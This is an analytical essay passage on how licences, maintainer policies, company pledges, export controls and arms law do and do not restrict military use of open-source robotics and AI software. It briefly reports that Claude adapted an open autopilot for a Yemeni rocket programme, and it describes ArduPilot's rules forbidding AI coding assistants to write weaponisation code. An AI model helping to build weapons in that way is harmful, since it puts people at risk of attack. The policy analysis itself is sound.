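Despite these limits, a military ban can still influence large companies, which check the licences of the software they use because customers, investors and insurers may ask about them. Meta's exception is some evidence that its ban affected such firms, since Meta would have had less reason to announce that Lockheed Martin and the others were exempt if they had been willing to ignore the ban. Nobody seems to have measured how many projects chose other software because of a licence.

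Section 1498 protects contractors only when they act for the US government with its authorisation or consent. It probably doesn't cover a start-up that builds a weapon on its own initiative before finding a buyer, and it doesn't cover a company's sales to foreign armies. A copyright holder could seek a court order against either company.

A ban on military use also gives the owner grounds for a takedown. If a military version of a restricted toolkit appears on GitHub, the owner can send a copyright notice, and American hosting companies usually remove the material to avoid liability. The owner of code under BSD or the GPL has no such grounds if the military version meets the licence's ordinary conditions. Takedowns don't remove copies from private servers, but they could make a restricted toolkit harder to find and update, which matters most to small users.

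A ban on military use also puts the developer's objection on public record. Meta could call the Chinese military's use of Llama unauthorised, which it couldn't have done if the model had been released under plain Apache 2.0. Mengotti compared his clause to the rule against commercial use in amateur radio, which he said almost every operator respected, but the radio rule is easier to enforce. Governments license radio amateurs and can withdraw their licences, and other amateurs can hear violations on the air. Russ Nelson, a pacifist and founding board member of the Open Source Initiative, was more realistic. He told Gasperson that people who feel strongly about war sometimes take actions they know won't work, to make clear that they won't support it.

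These benefits and the drawbacks both come mostly from people who obey licences. A Ukrainian company that sells to European governments has to worry about copyright claims, while a Russian volunteer group hardly does. A general military ban could therefore put more pressure on the side that many developers would rather help. Stallman opposes such bans partly because he doesn't condemn fighting back.

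He also worries about what would happen if many developers wrote their own restrictions. A robot may depend on hundreds of packages. If one banned military use, another banned police use and a third banned animal experiments, a university would have to check them all before starting a project, and might find that no permitted use was left. He expects that most users would give up and buy closed software.

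Stallman thinks developers can legitimately influence how people use their programs by choosing which features to write. No developer has to add a function that mainly serves a purpose they dislike. Someone else can still add it to a fork, but they have to do the work themselves.

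## Maintainers' refusals and companies' pledges

An open-source licence lets an arms maker use the code, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help. A project's maintainers, who answer questions and decide what goes into the official version, can refuse to work with arms makers. Companies that sell robots can turn buyers away or stop repairing robots that somebody has armed.

### What they can withhold

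Maintainers of an open autopilot can refuse to help a company that makes attack drones. If the company asks about a fault on the project's forum, they can decline to answer or block the company. A maintainer who knows that part of the code might find the cause in an hour, while the company's own engineers might need a week. If the company repairs the fault itself and offers the repair to the project, the maintainers review the code, which often uncovers mistakes, and decide whether to merge it into the official version. The project then maintains any merged code in later releases. If the maintainers refuse the repair, the company has to maintain its own altered copy, as Russian volunteers already do with Betaflight.

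Turning down a general repair would leave farmers with the same fault, so refusal makes most sense for features that mainly serve weapons.

A project can also decline a sponsor or contract, or object to the use of its name. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, covers the code but grants no general right to use the project's trademarks. A trademark could stop a company from advertising a missile as officially approved, but not from using the project's software in it. It would probably not have deterred the Russians who named their version "Totalitarian Betaflight".

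Robot makers have more to withhold than software maintainers because their customers need a physical product. They can refuse to sell a robot, or deny software updates, repairs and warranty cover after a sale. But both maintainers and sellers have to know who the user is, and maintainers can withhold little from someone who downloads code anonymously and never asks for help.

### Open Robotics and military money

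Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, had to defend its position in 2018 after several users objected, in the forum thread *ROSCon 2018 Program Published* (2018), to the programme for that year's ROS conference. The programme included a talk on ROS-M, the US military's collection of ROS software, and named the Open Source Robotics Foundation, the body behind Open Robotics, among its supporters.

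Brian Gerkey, who led Open Robotics, replied that the organisation would not exist without the Pentagon. A DARPA contract had let its founders set up on their own in 2012 and had paid about ten people for more than three years. A later grant, one-third of it from the US Army, paid about four people to maintain ROS and start ROS 2. Government money, mostly from the Pentagon, fell from more than 85% of the organisation's funding in 2013 to less than 25% in 2017, so it could much more easily afford to turn down a military project.

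Gerkey said that everything Open Robotics built with government money was open source, so it could not take on classified or export-controlled projects, which ruled out nearly all weapons-related work. It also judged the intentions behind each project and had declined many. He was "quite sure" that armed robots running ROS existed somewhere, but said the Open Source Definition left no way to forbid them. Making this work open source keeps Open Robotics' engineers out of secret weapons programmes, but it also makes everything they build for the Pentagon available to weapon makers.

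One of the objectors accepted this answer, saying that Open Robotics would cross a line only if it contributed directly to weapons or to a thinly disguised weapons project. Another rejected it. This critic did not object to taking Pentagon money for civilian work but thought that supporting ROS-M meant taking sides in wars, and pointed out that Gerkey had neither denied the support nor explained his moral standard. The criticism is fair, since most of Gerkey's reply was about funding.

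Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) states the policy more fully. Open Robotics wrote that its permissive licences made it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit weapons use, but that it would not use its expertise or labour for "directly assisting" such work. Indirect help is harder to avoid, because ROS-M benefits whenever Open Robotics improves ROS.

### ArduPilot's code of conduct

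ArduPilot's developers wrote rules for themselves. According to minutes posted by Craig Elder, they discussed on a call before the vote whether the rules should cover members' own consulting work. They also discussed aircraft that carry people, and someone asked how ArduPilot could get better at flying them if its developers weren't allowed to try. *Dev Call Jan 15, 2018 2300 UTC* (2018) lists the rules as passed.

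ArduPilot's code of conduct (2018) forbids developers from knowingly supporting the arming of vehicles that run ArduPilot or assisting projects in which the software would control human lives. Developers who have reason to think that a vehicle may become a weapon must try to find out what the work is for. Most of the code applies only when someone is representing the project, but these rules apply all the time, so a developer can't do weapons work as a private consultant either. Maintainers may reject contributions and ban contributors, temporarily or permanently.

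The rules bind only people who take part in the project, so they had no effect on Operation Spiderweb. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the development team wrote that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses. He added that the project fully supports search-and-rescue equipment, which can be close to military equipment. Another user wrote of having always "cringed a bit" at ArduPilot's support for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because a bomber could use the same function.

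ArduPilot has since extended its refusal to AI coding assistants. Its guidelines for them, kept in the code repository, forbid them to generate code that supports weaponisation. Coding agents commonly read such files when they start work on a project, so the instruction may reach people who never contact the developers. Cases like the Yemeni rocket programme, where Claude adapted an open autopilot, involve no request to the maintainers. But the guidelines are written for contributions to the official project, and ArduPilot cannot enforce them on a private copy.

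The war in Ukraine has made neutrality harder to defend within the ArduPilot community. In the thread *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a user asked whether anyone was testing the software against electronic warfare in Ukraine. The first reply cited the code of conduct, and a user answered that the Russians probably wouldn't "struggle with the moral dilemma" of using ArduPilot. Someone speaking for the project then wrote that it took no part in any war and would not discuss military matters. In the earlier thread, another user praised the R18, a Ukrainian drone that runs ArduPilot, for defending civilians, and wrote that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty.

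Refusing everyone is consistent, but it may not affect both armies equally. A Ukrainian engineer may have more reason to ask openly on an English-language forum than a Russian engineer, who can get help from volunteers at home. Neutrality may not protect the project either. OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) warned that ArduPilot might face pressure, including cyberattacks, because Ukraine's use of it had become so prominent.

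Other suppliers of open drone technology have chosen differently. The *Code of Conduct* of Holybro, which makes autopilot hardware, rules out sales for military drones anywhere and all sales to Russia, Belarus and the occupied parts of Ukraine. Holybro can therefore sell to a Ukrainian farmer but not to a Ukrainian maker of attack drones. Auterion, the largest contributor to PX4, openly supplies Ukraine's armed forces. PX4's own position is less clear to outsiders. A newcomer asked about it in *Questions About PX4 Use in Regulated or Government Applications*, but the thread closed automatically after 90 days with no visible reply.

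### The 2022 open letter

In October 2022 six organisations promised in a letter not to arm general-purpose robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) named them as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Robert Playter, Boston Dynamics' chief executive, said he was worried about individuals' makeshift attempts to arm robots that anyone could buy. Before the letter, Russian media had shown a Go1, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, with a rocket launcher on its back. Unitree told the South China Morning Post that its robots were for civilian use only. It blamed resellers and said it couldn't trace where the machine had come from.

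In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, published by ANYbotics, the signatories pledge not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They promise to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They say they do not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

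Armies can therefore still be customers. Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* commits the company to working with military agencies and police on jobs such as inspecting unexploded bombs. The company objects to weapons partly because it needs public trust if people are to accept robots where they live and work. PAL Robotics later endorsed the letter and went further by opposing any military use. Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to the US military, did not sign, as Task & Purpose noted.

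### The charge of hypocrisy

Soon a critic on the ROS forum argued that some signatories were already breaking their pledge. In *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, he pointed to a US Army project that had fitted sensors and ROS-based driving software to four of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots. Clearpath's wheeled vehicles had been used to develop software intended for the Army's robotic combat vehicles. He also resented being scolded for mounting a toy gel gun on his own Unitree robot while others in the same community contributed to ROS-M.

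The thread drew only brief replies, none of them from the companies it accused. Boston Dynamics can fairly reply that a Spot carrying sensors for soldiers is not armed, and the critic's only evidence that its staff had helped was a rhetorical question. The charge against Clearpath is more serious, because if it knowingly supplied test vehicles for software meant for an armed machine, it supported weaponisation in the ordinary sense of the word. It could reply that the pledge concerns its own robots and software, and that the armed vehicle would be someone else's.

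The dispute over Open Robotics' pledge is about what "support" means. If it includes providing software that weapon makers find useful, Open Robotics could keep its pledge only by taking ROS offline. It evidently meant deliberate, direct help. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the pledge much weaker than many people would assume from the headline.

### Armed robots from a signatory

Unitree is the clearest test of the letter because people have repeatedly armed its robots since it signed. In autumn 2023 US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree's larger B1 robots in a joint exercise with Cambodia. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) reports that these robots carried assault rifles. In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video of a robot dog firing a rifle, with a close-up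 of the Go2 logo. That July, two armed Unitree robots took part in military training at a college in Chongqing.

None of this proves that Unitree armed a robot or sold one to an army. The company says it doesn't sell to China's military, and in August 2025 it blamed third parties for all the military modifications. Sun thinks this is broadly true. He says state subsidies and university purchases bring civilian robots into military research without any order to the manufacturer.

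There is more reason to doubt the promise to review customers. The research firm Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, that it was buying Unitree equipment for "weapon science and technology". If Unitree saw the documents, a review of intended uses should have stopped the sale. If it didn't, perhaps because a reseller handled the order, the review was too shallow to find a purpose that the buyer had put in writing.

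Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 would prevent Unitree from disclosing details of the military's use of its robots. Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions about this use.

Martina, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, traced Unitree's robot designs to American university research funded by the US Army and DARPA. He found nothing underhanded in this, since the researchers had published their findings to help the field progress. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had cited the work in his 2016 master's thesis, which also mentioned defence as a possible application.

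### Resellers, repairs and lost access

| Commitment | Whom or what it restricts | Unarmed military use | Stated penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Robotics' policy | Its own direct help | Not ruled out | None |
| ArduPilot's code | Its developers, including their private work | Not ruled out | Rejected contributions, bans |
| The 2022 letter | Signatories' own work, with customer reviews "when possible" | Allowed | None |
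| Boston Dynamics' sales terms | Its customers | Allowed | Loss of warranty, updates and repairs |
| Holybro's code | Its own sales | No sales for military drones or vehicles | Refusal to sell |

The letter doesn't mention resellers, and it sets up no body to investigate complaints or expel a signatory. A company can, however, penalise misuse through its sales contract. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) voids the warranty if a customer intentionally uses the robot as a weapon, to enable a weapon, or to harm or intimidate. According to its *FAQ*, the company also stops updating, servicing and repairing a robot after any breach. In 2020 it said it could refuse to renew the robot's licence, and NDTV reported that this would eventually deactivate the robot.

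These penalties matter more for an expensive robot. Kharon puts the price of a Spot at $75,000, which would buy more than 40 of Unitree's Go2s at their starting price of $1,600. An owner who loses repairs on a Spot loses a substantial investment. Unitree would also have to identify an owner before cutting them off, which it said it couldn't do in the Russian case.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has lost access for arming a robot. Boston Dynamics describes its penalties but gives no example of applying them. ArduPilot promises confidentiality to people who report violations, so a ban might not become public. The refusal to discuss Ukraine on ArduPilot's forum is a public example of help being withheld, but the person asking may not have broken any rule.

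Governments have acted against Unitree more openly. In June 2026 the Pentagon put the company on a list of Chinese military companies, which limits the US military's future use of its technology. In July US regulators banned imports of future foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. Neither measure enforces the letter, and the import ban, as Martina describes it, would presumably also cover robots that ANYbotics makes in Switzerland, whether or not ANYbotics has kept its promise.

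The American signatories have not obviously abandoned their pledge. Boston Dynamics kept its ban on weapons in its sales terms dated December 2025. Agility Robotics sees potential for its humanoid robot Digit in defence logistics, which the letter allows. Foundation Future Industries, a competitor that is not among the six signatories, is going further. Semafor reports that it has a $24 million Pentagon deal and is testing humanoids in Ukraine that can inspect and transport weapons. A signatory might call that logistics too, but Boston Dynamics forbids customers to use Spot "to enable any weapon", which could well cover carrying ammunition to a gun crew.

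## Export controls and weapons law for published software

Export-control law requires exporters to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Unlike voluntary pledges, it carries criminal penalties, which can reach 20 years in prison under the main American statute. It is the area of law most directly concerned with keeping technology from hostile armies, but it rarely affects open-source robotics because most of its rules exempt software that anyone can already download.

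### How export control works

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the purpose. Governments publish lists of sensitive items, such as high-grade thermal cameras, and specify which countries each item needs a licence for. They also name buyers, including many arms makers, that exporters need permission to send even ordinary goods to. Some purposes are enough on their own to require a licence. An office computer needs no licence for most countries, but it may need one if the seller knows that it will be used to help design missiles.

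In the United States, the State Department controls weapons, and software designed for them, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls dual-use and ordinary items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR don't cover anything that the State Department exclusively controls, so a developer has to work out which rules apply before looking for an exemption. Under both sets of rules, sending files abroad electronically counts as an export, and showing unpublished source code to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can also count as one.

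Other countries' lists look similar because 42 states coordinate them through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. Russia is a member, but China and Israel are not.

### Why publication usually removes the controls

Under the American exemption, unclassified software is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting it on a public website is enough. The developer doesn't need permission first, and the exemption applies even if the software would otherwise be on the control list.

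Section 734.8 gives similar protection to fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Under this section, a robotics laboratory can discuss unfinished code with foreign colleagues if it intends to publish the results. A laboratory can lose this protection by accepting military funding that comes with such restrictions. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control drones in flight with electrically charged gas. He gave restricted data to graduate students from China and Iran and took some of it to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

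The Wassenaar Arrangement's notes exempt software and technology "in the public domain" from its dual-use list. In copyright law, the term describes works that nobody owns, but the notes apply it to anything available without restrictions on passing it on, even if it is copyrighted. Code under the GPL therefore qualifies. Switzerland belongs to the arrangement, which helps to explain why the Swiss economic affairs office first thought that PX4 fell outside the export rules.

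The American arms regulations (ITAR) are stricter. In CustomsMobile's copy, software directly related to weapons counts as technical data, which needs a licence, but information in the public domain does not. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes public websites without access controls in that exemption. But NASA's *ITAR Definitions* adds that general public release requires approval by the responsible government agency. A developer who wrote control software specifically for a missile therefore could not safely assume that putting it on GitHub would exempt it from the ITAR.

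The EAR exemption also excludes some published encryption software, unless it meets extra conditions. Files for making a firearm remain controlled if they are on the internet and ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for printing a pistol, and the resulting lawsuit was settled in 2018. When the government moved most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's rules in 2020, it added the firearm exception so that such files would not become exempt.

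The firearm rule is close to a legal test of how ready a file is for misuse, since a general drawing of a gun can be exempt but a file that a machine can use immediately is not. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar rule for flight software that is ready to load onto an attack drone. But unlike a file for making a pistol, the same autopilot build can fly a drone carrying either a camera or a bomb, so the department would have to base the rule on features that only a weapon needs.

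Restricting access to software can bring it under export control. If a laboratory gives a toolkit only to approved users and forbids them to share it, the toolkit is not "published" under section 734.7. The laboratory may then need a licence for some foreign users, even though it could have released the toolkit to everyone without one.

### Posting, emailing and adapting a navigation library

Suppose an American developer writes a navigation library for delivery robots. A foreign arms maker wants it for an armed ground vehicle.

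The developer can post the library publicly without an export licence, even if arms makers are likely to download it. The code isn't subject to the EAR once it is public, and its author designed it for deliveries, so it isn't a weapons item under the ITAR.

Emailing the arms maker a copy of the public version doesn't change the code's status. But economic sanctions are separate, and Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even public information to a sanctioned country may need a licence. The publication exemption also doesn't cover an unpublished version with a better route planner, so a developer who attaches one has to check the item, destination, buyer and purpose.

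Helping the arms maker adapt the library is the most likely of the three to need permission. Under the ITAR, helping a foreigner design or develop a weapon is a "defense service", and the State Department has long held that this can be true even if the helper uses only public information. The developer would usually need approval even if the customer were in an allied country. A maintainer who answers a routine question on a public forum is much safer, but one who knowingly guided a foreign arms maker through the whole adaptation there could not count on the forum being public as a defence.

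A developer in the European Union would face somewhat different rules. EU Regulation 2021/821 treats emailing software to someone outside the EU, or making it available to them online, as an export. Its control list exempts software in the public domain, as Wassenaar's does. Under Article 4, however, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if the authorities give notice that it may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Military use includes building the item into a weapon. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

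The public-domain exemption takes published software off the list, but Article 4 applies to items that aren't on the list. Read literally, Article 4 could require a licence to email public code to a Russian missile factory. It is much less likely to affect an ordinary public posting, because the developer has no particular buyer in mind and usually doesn't know of any military purpose. The American exemption avoids this problem by taking published software out of the EAR entirely, including its controls on buyers and purposes.

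The military end-use clause is also limited to embargoed destinations, so it wouldn't apply to an arms maker in India or Brazil. Whether it applies to China is doubtful, because the EU's 1989 arms embargo on China is a political declaration and the regulation covers only embargoes with a more formal legal basis.

Article 8 of the same regulation covers technical assistance related to items on the control list when the assistance may serve one of the purposes in Article 4. It exempts assistance that consists of passing on public information. EU sanctions on Russia go further and ban technical assistance related to military goods. Software specially modified for a weapon may also be on the separate military list, for which each member state issues its own licences.

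| Act | Developer in the United States | Developer in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posting the library for everyone | No licence | No licence in ordinary circumstances |
| Emailing the posted version to the arms maker | No export licence, but sanctions may forbid it | Usually none; uncertain for a known military use in an embargoed country |
| Emailing an unpublished version | Depends on item, destination, buyer and purpose | Depends on the same things |
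| Helping to fit it to the weapon | Usually needs State Department approval | May need a national licence; banned for Russian weapons |

An arms maker with good engineers can download the library and adapt it without contacting the developer. Export control therefore restricts outside help, which matters most to arms makers whose own engineers can't do the work.

### Controls on model weights

The ENFORCE Act, which supporters promoted after ChatBIT, would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to restrict exports of AI systems that threaten national security. It would also have let the department require Americans to get licences for some work with foreigners on such systems. A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 in May 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Whether it would have stopped open releases depended largely on how the department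 used its new authority, because the exemption for published software is in a regulation, which the department had already narrowed for firearm files.

In January 2025, the Biden administration instead used existing powers to issue the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. The bureau cited, among other reasons, an intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military applications.

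The rule did not apply to published weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the rule did "not in any way inhibit" their publication. The rule would not have affected ChatBIT, whose developers used weights that Meta had released for download.

Publishing one model could even have exempted closed models from control. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that entry 4E091 did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a company could have exported closed weights trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence under that entry. This makes some sense, because controlling a model does little good when a stronger one is publicly available. But training compute is only a rough measure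 of ability, so a large published model that wrote flight software poorly could have exempted a smaller closed model that wrote it well.

Companies never had to comply with the weight controls. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, however, and the law firm Pillsbury later warned that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring cases under the export-control statute. Although the administration had promised not to enforce the rule, a later one might.

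The formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule came on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule removed most of it, including entry 4E091. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) adds that the new rule deleted the regulations' definition of "model weights" and a provision covering some models produced abroad. Gayed writes for investors and welcomes the repeal as deregulation, but the same rule tightened several controls on chips.

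As of early December 2026, the United States has no export control aimed specifically at model weights. A company that sent unpublished weights to a blacklisted Chinese arms maker could still break the general rules on buyers and purposes. If the company published the same weights for everyone, the arms maker could download them lawfully under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### Source code and free speech

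If Congress or the Commerce Department tried to control publication, it would face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision never became binding precedent.

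A US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court noted that code also makes computers do things, and that national security can justify some regulation. The government could probably defend a narrow rule on missile-guidance code more easily than a licence requirement for all robotics software.

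Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. A programmer can learn how ArduPilot keeps a drone level by reading its source code, but nobody can learn much by reading the numbers in a neural network. The government could therefore argue that weights are more like a machine part than speech. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights to communicate results and let others check them. No American court has settled the question. Developers in other countries may not have equivalent protection, and their governments may restrict publication.

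### Jetson modules and the resale problem

Governments can control hardware more directly than software because someone has to make and ship each unit. But resale can defeat even strict rules, as the Jetson modules aboard Russian attack drones show. The United States requires licences for almost all chips going to Russia, and Nvidia says it doesn't sell the modules there. However, a distributor can lawfully sell one to a robotics company in a third country, and that company or a later buyer can send it on to Russia. Nvidia may know only the distributor in this chain.

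Drone production requires few modules by the standards of the electronics trade. At the reported rate of up to 50 V2U drones a day, with one module each, Russia would need up to about 1,500 modules a month, which would cost perhaps several hundred thousand dollars at ordinary prices. A state at war can easily afford that, and the modules are small enough to hide among other goods.

Smugglers have to buy another module for each new drone, whereas one successful software download is enough for an entire fleet. Customs officers can seize a shipment of modules, investigators can trace serial numbers from wrecks, and a reseller who gets caught can lose its supply. Export controls can therefore make the module trade slower and more expensive even when they fail to stop it.

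Recent US controls have focused on much larger computers. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping users from renting chips abroad that they could not import. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, partly because buyers there might divert chips elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre control still applies if a later owner resells a chip or changes its use.

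The new rule's thresholds leave out most of the hardware relevant to armed robots. The limit for a data centre is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed, which is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips rated at roughly 15,800 each. Sixteen H100s, the number of export-controlled chips that one Chinese military laboratory requested, would use about 2% of that limit. The most powerful Jetson Orin module is rated at about 1,100, well below the main threshold of 4,800 for controlled AI chips. Controls on exports to Russia still apply to a Jetson, but the rules designed to slow the training of large models do not apply.

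A stricter rule on Nvidia's Jetson modules could require licences for more countries or oblige distributors to identify final buyers. It would also burden the universities and farm-robot companies that the modules are meant for. The rule might be worthwhile for large orders, since a laboratory rarely needs hundreds of modules a month, but smugglers could split their purchases into smaller orders to avoid it.

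### Legal review of weapons

The laws of war apply to an army whether it bought its software or downloaded it. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review each new weapon or method of warfare before using it, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

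When an army adds an open vision model to a drone and lets the drone choose targets, its lawyers need to know what the finished drone will attack, how often it confuses a bus with a troop carrier, and whether commanders can limit where it operates. Open code can help because the army's engineers can inspect it, but they can't tell from the code alone how the drone will behave in smoke or after the enemy changes its camouflage. They have to test the trained model aboard the drone itself.

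Software also changes more often than most weapons. The Red Cross's guidance calls for another review when a modification alters how a weapon works. Retraining a detector to recognise a new category of vehicle would seem to need one, while fixing a spelling mistake in a menu would not. Many updates fall between these examples. Russian volunteers released new versions of their drone software every two to four weeks, which would leave little time for a careful legal review of each one.

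The protocol requires the state that develops or acquires a weapon to review it. If somebody arms a drone that runs Betaflight, the software's maintainers don't have to review it. The state is still responsible when a charity gives drones directly to a military unit, though such gifts may bypass the procurement office where a review would normally happen. Only a minority of states are known to have formal review procedures, and they seldom publish the results. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a government reviewed a weapon badly, reviewed it in secret or never reviewed it.

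Individuals can be guilty of helping to commit a war crime, but an ordinary software publisher is unlikely to be. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person who supplies the means for a crime is guilty of assisting it only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Someone who posts a general autopilot for hobbyists does not have that purpose, though an engineer who adapts it for a planned attack on civilians may well have it.

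### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a legally binding agreement by 2026. Before the November 2026 review conference, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

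The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Løvold describes how supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

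The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to draw up an instrument by 2028. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said it could be seen positively or negatively. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, considers it a failure. The chair is right that the process survived, which was uncertain after Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. But the agreement places no new limit on any weapon, and the countries that weakened it can block the next text in the same way.

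Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. States could agree on a separate treaty faster and set clearer rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out of it. The treaty might still influence these countries if it made certain weapons harder to sell or to defend publicly.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably affect open-source developers only indirectly. It would bind the states that joined, which might then pass laws against making or transferring forbidden weapons. Those laws could reach a company that built a targeting system from open parts, but publishing one of those parts would be a different act from building the system. In 2019 the convention's members adopted a principle that their work should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous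 technology. Under another principle in the set, states should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire new weapons. A rule against publishing a general autopilot would be hard to reconcile with the first principle, while a rule against publishing a complete autonomous weapon design could be consistent with both.

### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly according to the risks of its uses. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company operates them. According to the act's preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

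The exclusion depends on purpose, so the act can cover one use of a piece of software and not another. If a company retrains an open vision model solely to find tanks for an army, the act does not cover the resulting system. If the company then sells the system to border police, the act applies, and the system may have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The act also covers a product sold for both military and civilian use, although its purely military use remains excluded.

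Open-source AI systems have a separate exemption unless they fall into certain categories, such as high-risk or prohibited systems. The act also relieves many publishers of open general-purpose models of some paperwork. Publishers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must still assess and reduce serious risks, even if they release the weights openly. The act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

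This is one of the few rules that bind publishers because of what their models could do. The EU's code of practice for such companies lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks they must always examine. Conventional drones are not on that list, though companies must also look for other systemic risks. A small detector such as YOLO, which Russia's V2U reportedly uses, is far below the threshold.

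## Assessing and limiting a release

Export controls and weapons law mostly do not restrict published software, so developers usually decide for themselves whether and how to release their work. Few roboticists have any training for this decision. Righetti and Boulanin propose a procedure taken from ordinary risk management and four changes to the field that would encourage its use.

### Identifying and rating the risk

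The first step in the procedure is to ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Righetti and Boulanin think identifying possible misuse is usually easy, since the general scenarios are well known. For example, vision-based navigation software could guide a drone strike. Abstract research is harder to judge because its applications may not exist yet.

Likelihood depends mostly on how ready the release is for misuse. To judge severity, a laboratory should ask who or what would be harmed, whether the harm would happen once in one place or repeatedly over a wide area, and whether it would follow directly from the misuse or through a chain of later events. Righetti and Boulanin recommend involving other people, since the developers of a path planner may know little about armed groups.

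The laboratory can then accept the risk and publish, avoid it by pausing or withholding the work, mitigate it, or "transfer" it by warning colleagues or alerting a government. "Transfer" is an odd word here because a government that receives a warning has not agreed to do anything, whereas an insurer agrees to pay for the loss, and any victims still bear the harm. The laboratory also has to weigh the benefits of publishing. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that this judgement is partly subjective, and a company, a university and a town under drone attack may judge the same release very differently.

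### Three toolkits in a risk matrix

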